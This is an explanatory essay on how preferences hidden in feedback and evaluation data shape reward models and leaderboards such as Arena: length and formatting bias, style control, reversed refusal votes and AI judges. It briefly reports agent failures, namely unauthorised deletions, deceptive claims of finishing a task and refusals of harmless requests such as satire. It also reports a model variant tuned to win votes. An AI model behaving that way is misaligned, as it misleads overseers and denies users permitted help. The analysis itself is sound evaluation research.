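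Liu and colleagues also found that training exaggerated imbalances in the data when models answered questions without reasoning first. Reward models can also exaggerate imbalances in style. *A Long Way to Go* found that the longer response wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. Removing most of a bias from the data may therefore leave enough for the model to relearn it.

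A leaning can also survive in other models. When Liu and colleagues used their models to train smaller ones on tasks with no explicit opinion questions, the smaller models still picked up the leanings. A developer who corrects one model would need to check any others trained on its outputs.

### Who decides which preferences to correct?

In each of these corrections, somebody's judgement overrides the original feedback. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that trial users had seemed to like, and said it was responsible for interpreting their feedback correctly. Movva and colleagues overruled Arena voters. Few people would object to reversing a vote for help with a crime, but the researchers' description of the preference also covers sexual requests, and people disagree about which of those an assistant should refuse.

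Goodfire's examples are even more debatable. One of the five highest-ranked pairs began with a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The model wrote the poem in the preferred response and declined in the rejected one. Swapping that label trains the model to refuse a kind of satire. At the other end of the ranking, the preferred responses were refusals, including one to a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The ranking shows which pairs resemble the unwanted behaviour, but someone still has to decide which refusals are justified. Deleting a pair is more cautious than swapping its label, because it doesn't teach the opposite preference, but it also requires a decision about what the model shouldn't learn.

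Aiming for neutrality still requires value judgements. Liu and colleagues counted a model as balanced if, on questions where the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans differed, it matched each party equally often. A model could meet this standard by siding with Democrats on abortion and Republicans on guns, or the other way round, and many people in both parties would object to either combination. The researchers also had to choose which groups to balance.

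OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since written on its alignment blog that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input". But in its accounts of the goblins and GPT-4o, the company made the decisions itself.

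Movva and colleagues suggest letting users set some preferences, such as whether answers come as lists or paragraphs, but not personalising political ones. This gives users more control, but the developer still decides which preferences are safe to personalise. Publishing the edited pairs would at least let outsiders challenge the developer's choices. Goodfire linked its examples to their entries in the public dataset, so anyone can read the two responses about the poem and judge whether the original label was wrong.

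## How do hidden values in evaluation data change scores and rankings?

Leaderboards use people's votes to rank models, so models that show more of a trait voters favour tend to rank higher. The preferences behind those votes can therefore matter even if no developer trains on them.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now just Arena, hides the models' names until visitors have voted. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site scores models with the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Elo system for chess players. It works like the formula for reward models, except that each score belongs to a whole language model instead of a single response. On the usual Elo scale,

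P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A 50-point lead gives the leader about a 57% chance, and a 100-point lead about 64%. Only the differences between scores have any meaning. For one analysis, LMArena (2025) fixed an old model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 and measured every other model against it.

In the Arena data that Findeis and colleagues studied, voters chose the better-formatted answer 62% of the time. If formatting caused those choices, a model that always formatted its answers better than another model with equally good answers would be rated about 85 points higher (400 × log₁₀(0.62 / 0.38)). If the two models' answers differed in formatting only half the time, the gap would be about 42 points.

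The top models have similar scores. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models from 9.2 million votes, and only 34 points separated the first from the fifteenth, which gives the first a 55% chance of beating the fifteenth. A mild preference shared by many voters could therefore reorder the top of the table, provided that the leading models differ in the trait voters prefer. If they all use headings equally often, for example, voters' liking for headings doesn't help any of them against the others.

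### Reversing votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues measured how much Arena voters' dislike of refusals affects the scores. They reversed votes against refusals, as they had done to train a safer reward model, and recomputed the scores of 30 language models. Sixteen scores changed by at least 50 points. Claude-3.5-Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini-1.5-Pro, while Llama-4-Maverick fell five places. A 112-point gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent from 50% to 66%, if the opponent's score stayed the same.

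These changes are large partly because the researchers reversed the votes instead of deleting them. Suppose a model wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents, and 71 of its losses are votes against refusals. Turning those losses into wins adds about 50 points, while deleting them adds about 27.

Some of the reversed votes may also have had little to do with safety. If a voter rejected a refusal because it was rude or because the request was harmless, reversing the vote rewards the model for a bad answer.

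### Controlling for style

Arena's operators have adjusted their own scores since August 2024, when they introduced style control. Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds four style features to the regression that produces the scores:

log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

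Each β is a model's score before conversion to the Elo scale. Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, the difference is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, a 520-token answer is barely longer than a 500-token one (0.02), while a 40-token answer is much longer than a 20-token one (0.33).

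Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time, which is a lead of 100 points, and A's answers are always three times as long as B's. The difference in length divided by the total length, z, is then (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If the regression on all the votes gives length a coefficient of 0.8, length adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to A's log-odds, or about 69 points. The adjusted lead is about 31 points, and the regression predicts that A would win 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

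With the real votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Refusals are often short, so controlling for length may already offset part of the penalty for refusing, and its effect could overlap with the effect of reversing votes.

Length had the largest effect of the four features. This helps show whether Arena voters rewarded formatting or the length that tends to come with it, which Feedback Forensics couldn't determine. But headings, bold text and lists often occur together, so the regression may have split a single formatting effect among three coefficients.

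The method depends on separating a model's style from its ability. If each model always wrote answers of the same length, the regression couldn't separate the effect of a wordy model's length from the effect of its quality. In practice, the length gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt, and the regression can use this variation to separate the two effects. But an answer may also be longer because it contains more useful content. Li and colleagues give the example of an explained chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length would then take away credit the model had earned.

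The basic method also uses the same coefficients for every conversation. LMArena found them fairly stable over time, but they don't suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the operators noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. They made the unadjusted scores the default on the search leaderboard while they studied the difference.

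### Controlling for tone

In 2025 Arena's operators extended the method to control for emojis and tone. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each conversation's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama-4-Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

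Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests that this is often because users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. But Gemini is prompted to ignore the user's messages, so its labels can't separate requested insults from unprovoked ones. The regression treats both as style, even when the harsh tone is part of following the user's instruction.

### Two versions of one model

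Developers can tailor a model to voters' tastes, as Meta did with an experimental version of Llama-4-Maverick. This version competed on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different one to the public in April 2025. After users complained, the leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. They said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

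Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and used Feedback Forensics to compare the two sets of answers.

| The arena version's response… | Strength |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
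| is more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means the arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair. It doesn't measure how much longer the answers were, because an extra sentence and an extra page can produce the same mark.

Several of these differences match what Arena voters rewarded, including length, formatting and a positive tone. But the comparison doesn't show how many points each trait added, because nobody voted between the two sets of answers. The traits also don't explain how Meta produced the difference. The arena version was somewhat worse at following the requested format, so a developer who optimises for votes may give up something users need.

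The operators have since tightened their rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer who lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, the operators will remove the model until they can re-evaluate it.

But developers may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and they receive the results and conversation data privately. A developer who releases the highest-scoring variant is selecting for whatever voters like, even without training on the votes. The operators treat the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Those votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but they won't remove the advantage a variant gained by being wordier.

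### AI judges

Some evaluations replace the voters with a language model, which has preferences of its own. Findeis and colleagues compared human and AI judges on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. Because many people contributed labels, they split the experts' labels into two sets, and the non-experts' labels into two more. The table gives the strengths for the five traits on which the sets differed most.

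| Trait: the response… | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all favoured the same traits, and GPT-4-Turbo generally favoured them most. On verbosity and conciseness, however, GPT-4-Turbo was almost the same as the non-experts, while the experts cared less about length. GPT-4-Turbo differed more clearly from both groups on formatting and formality.

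These differences can affect scores. Suppose one of two models always gives the more verbose answer, and nothing else about the answers affects the result. With strengths of 0.31 for the experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo, the more verbose model would win about 65.5% of the experts' votes and 69% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Replacing the experts with GPT-4-Turbo would therefore increase its lead in the ranking by about 28 points, from 111 to 139.

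Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler heuristics than people, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts. Human inconsistency would produce a similar pattern. If GPT-4-Turbo chose at random in 10% of pairs, its strength for verbosity would fall from 0.38 to about 0.34, even if its preferences stayed the same. Experts may also pay more attention to qualities that the list of traits measures poorly, such as whether a technical answer is correct. Asking each judge to label some pairs twice would show how much of the gap comes from inconsistency.

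GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and newer judges may favor different answers, but they still make unstated choices. Pan and colleagues found that when a rubric didn't settle a conflict, GPT-6.1-sol often gave a verdict without stating the premise behind it.

AI judges also affect leaderboards based on human votes. LMArena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, each with its own ranking. In 2025, after the operators replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 for this task, the share of prompts in the "instruction following" category fell substantially. The operators attribute most of the fall to the new model classifying prompts more strictly, so the category's ranking came to depend on a narrower set of prompts.

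### Answer keys

The operators chose the new classifier using an answer key made by language models. Four large models labelled a small set of prompts, and a prompt counted as belonging to a category if at least two of them put it there, so a two–two split counted as a yes. Requiring three votes would have made the key stricter, and a different classifier might have scored best. The table of accuracy scores wouldn't show that the "correct" labels included cases on which the four models were evenly divided.

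A safety benchmark's answer key can contradict voters' preferences. RewardBench 2 counts the safe response as correct, but Arena voters often chose the unsafe one, so the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the original votes did badly on the benchmark's safety questions. A model's score on the benchmark or the leaderboard doesn't show that the two use different standards for a good answer.

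When a benchmark includes moral questions, its rankings can depend almost entirely on who wrote the answer key. For example, a benchmark might have 100 two-option questions, 20 of them contested, such as whether a doctor may withhold a diagnosis.

| | Undisputed questions (80) | Contested questions (20) | Total | Total with the contested answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |
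| Model B | 68 | 16 | 84 | 72 |

Model B beats model A by eight points when the answer key takes one side on the disputed questions, although A does better on everything people agree about. If the key uses the other side's answers, A wins by 16 points. An auditor can look for this problem by having people with different views answer the questions without seeing the key. The questions they disagree on then need a separate score, or a range of scores under the different keys.

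### Rubrics and scoring rules

A rubric needs a similar test, in which the auditor recomputes the totals with other defensible weights and checks whether the ranking changes. Reporting each criterion separately also helps, since one or two can dominate a total, as formal criteria did in the Korean essay study.

One of Arena's scoring rules rewarded something its designers hadn't intended. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by how they behave during longer tasks. Its Steerability score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake straight after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes nine of them when corrected, while another makes two and fixes one. The original rule would score the first at 90% and the second at 50%, although the second needed far fewer corrections. In September 2026 the operators began to assess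 every turn they could judge, so that models get credit for being right the first time.

They changed another score the following month. It had measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. The new version counts failures per command. Both old rules reflected a judgement that recovery was what mattered. That judgement can be reasonable, since someone supervising an unreliable agent may care a great deal about whether it responds to correction. But the operators decided that avoiding mistakes also mattered, and many models' positions in the ranking shifted as a result.

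The second revision also used a language model to decide whether a command had failed. The previous fixed rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. The model takes each command's purpose into account, which should prevent such errors, but outsiders can't check its reasoning as easily as a written rule.

Judgements like these become more contentious when a score concerns safety. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the agent deletes an old draft, people could reasonably disagree about whether the user authorised the deletion. Anyone who combines such failures into one number also has to decide how many unauthorised deletions are as bad as one deception.

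### Should leaderboards adjust their scores?

The case for adjusting scores is strongest when a preference has nothing to do with the answers. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes, people tended to favour the model on the left of the screen, so the operators added a term for position to the regression, as they had for length. This adjustment seems to harm no one, since no user wants a model because of where its answer appeared.

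They also added a term for the advantage a model had when an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same company. This correction is less clearly justified. If a model continues more smoothly from its own company's answers, users who stay with that company benefit. But the advantage also depends on which model happened to answer earlier, so counting it as general ability would be unfair.

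Adjusting for length is even more contentious. Supporters of style control can point out that a developer can easily make a model wordier, and that a buyer may want to know how good its answers are apart from their length. Critics can reply that some voters chose a longer or better-organised answer because it helped them more, so the adjustment replaces the users' judgement of what is useful with the operators'. Li and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

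Publishing both adjusted and unadjusted scores avoids much of the dispute, and Arena publishes both for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The unadjusted score better predicts which model people will choose, while the adjusted score estimates which they would choose if the answers looked alike. The adjusted score is useful to a company that will impose its own format.

Reversing votes is harder to justify for refusals. Movva and colleagues argue that nobody should evaluate models on preferences that they wouldn't want to train on. That argument supports reversing votes only if the voters were wrong, which is debatable for some of the requests. Li and colleagues mention the milder option of adding words associated with refusal to the style features. Refusing would then neither raise nor lower a model's score on average, but this would also apply to refusals of harmless requests,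 such as one for a soup recipe. A separate score for refusals would leave the popularity ranking unchanged, but its designers would still have to decide which requests a model ought to refuse.
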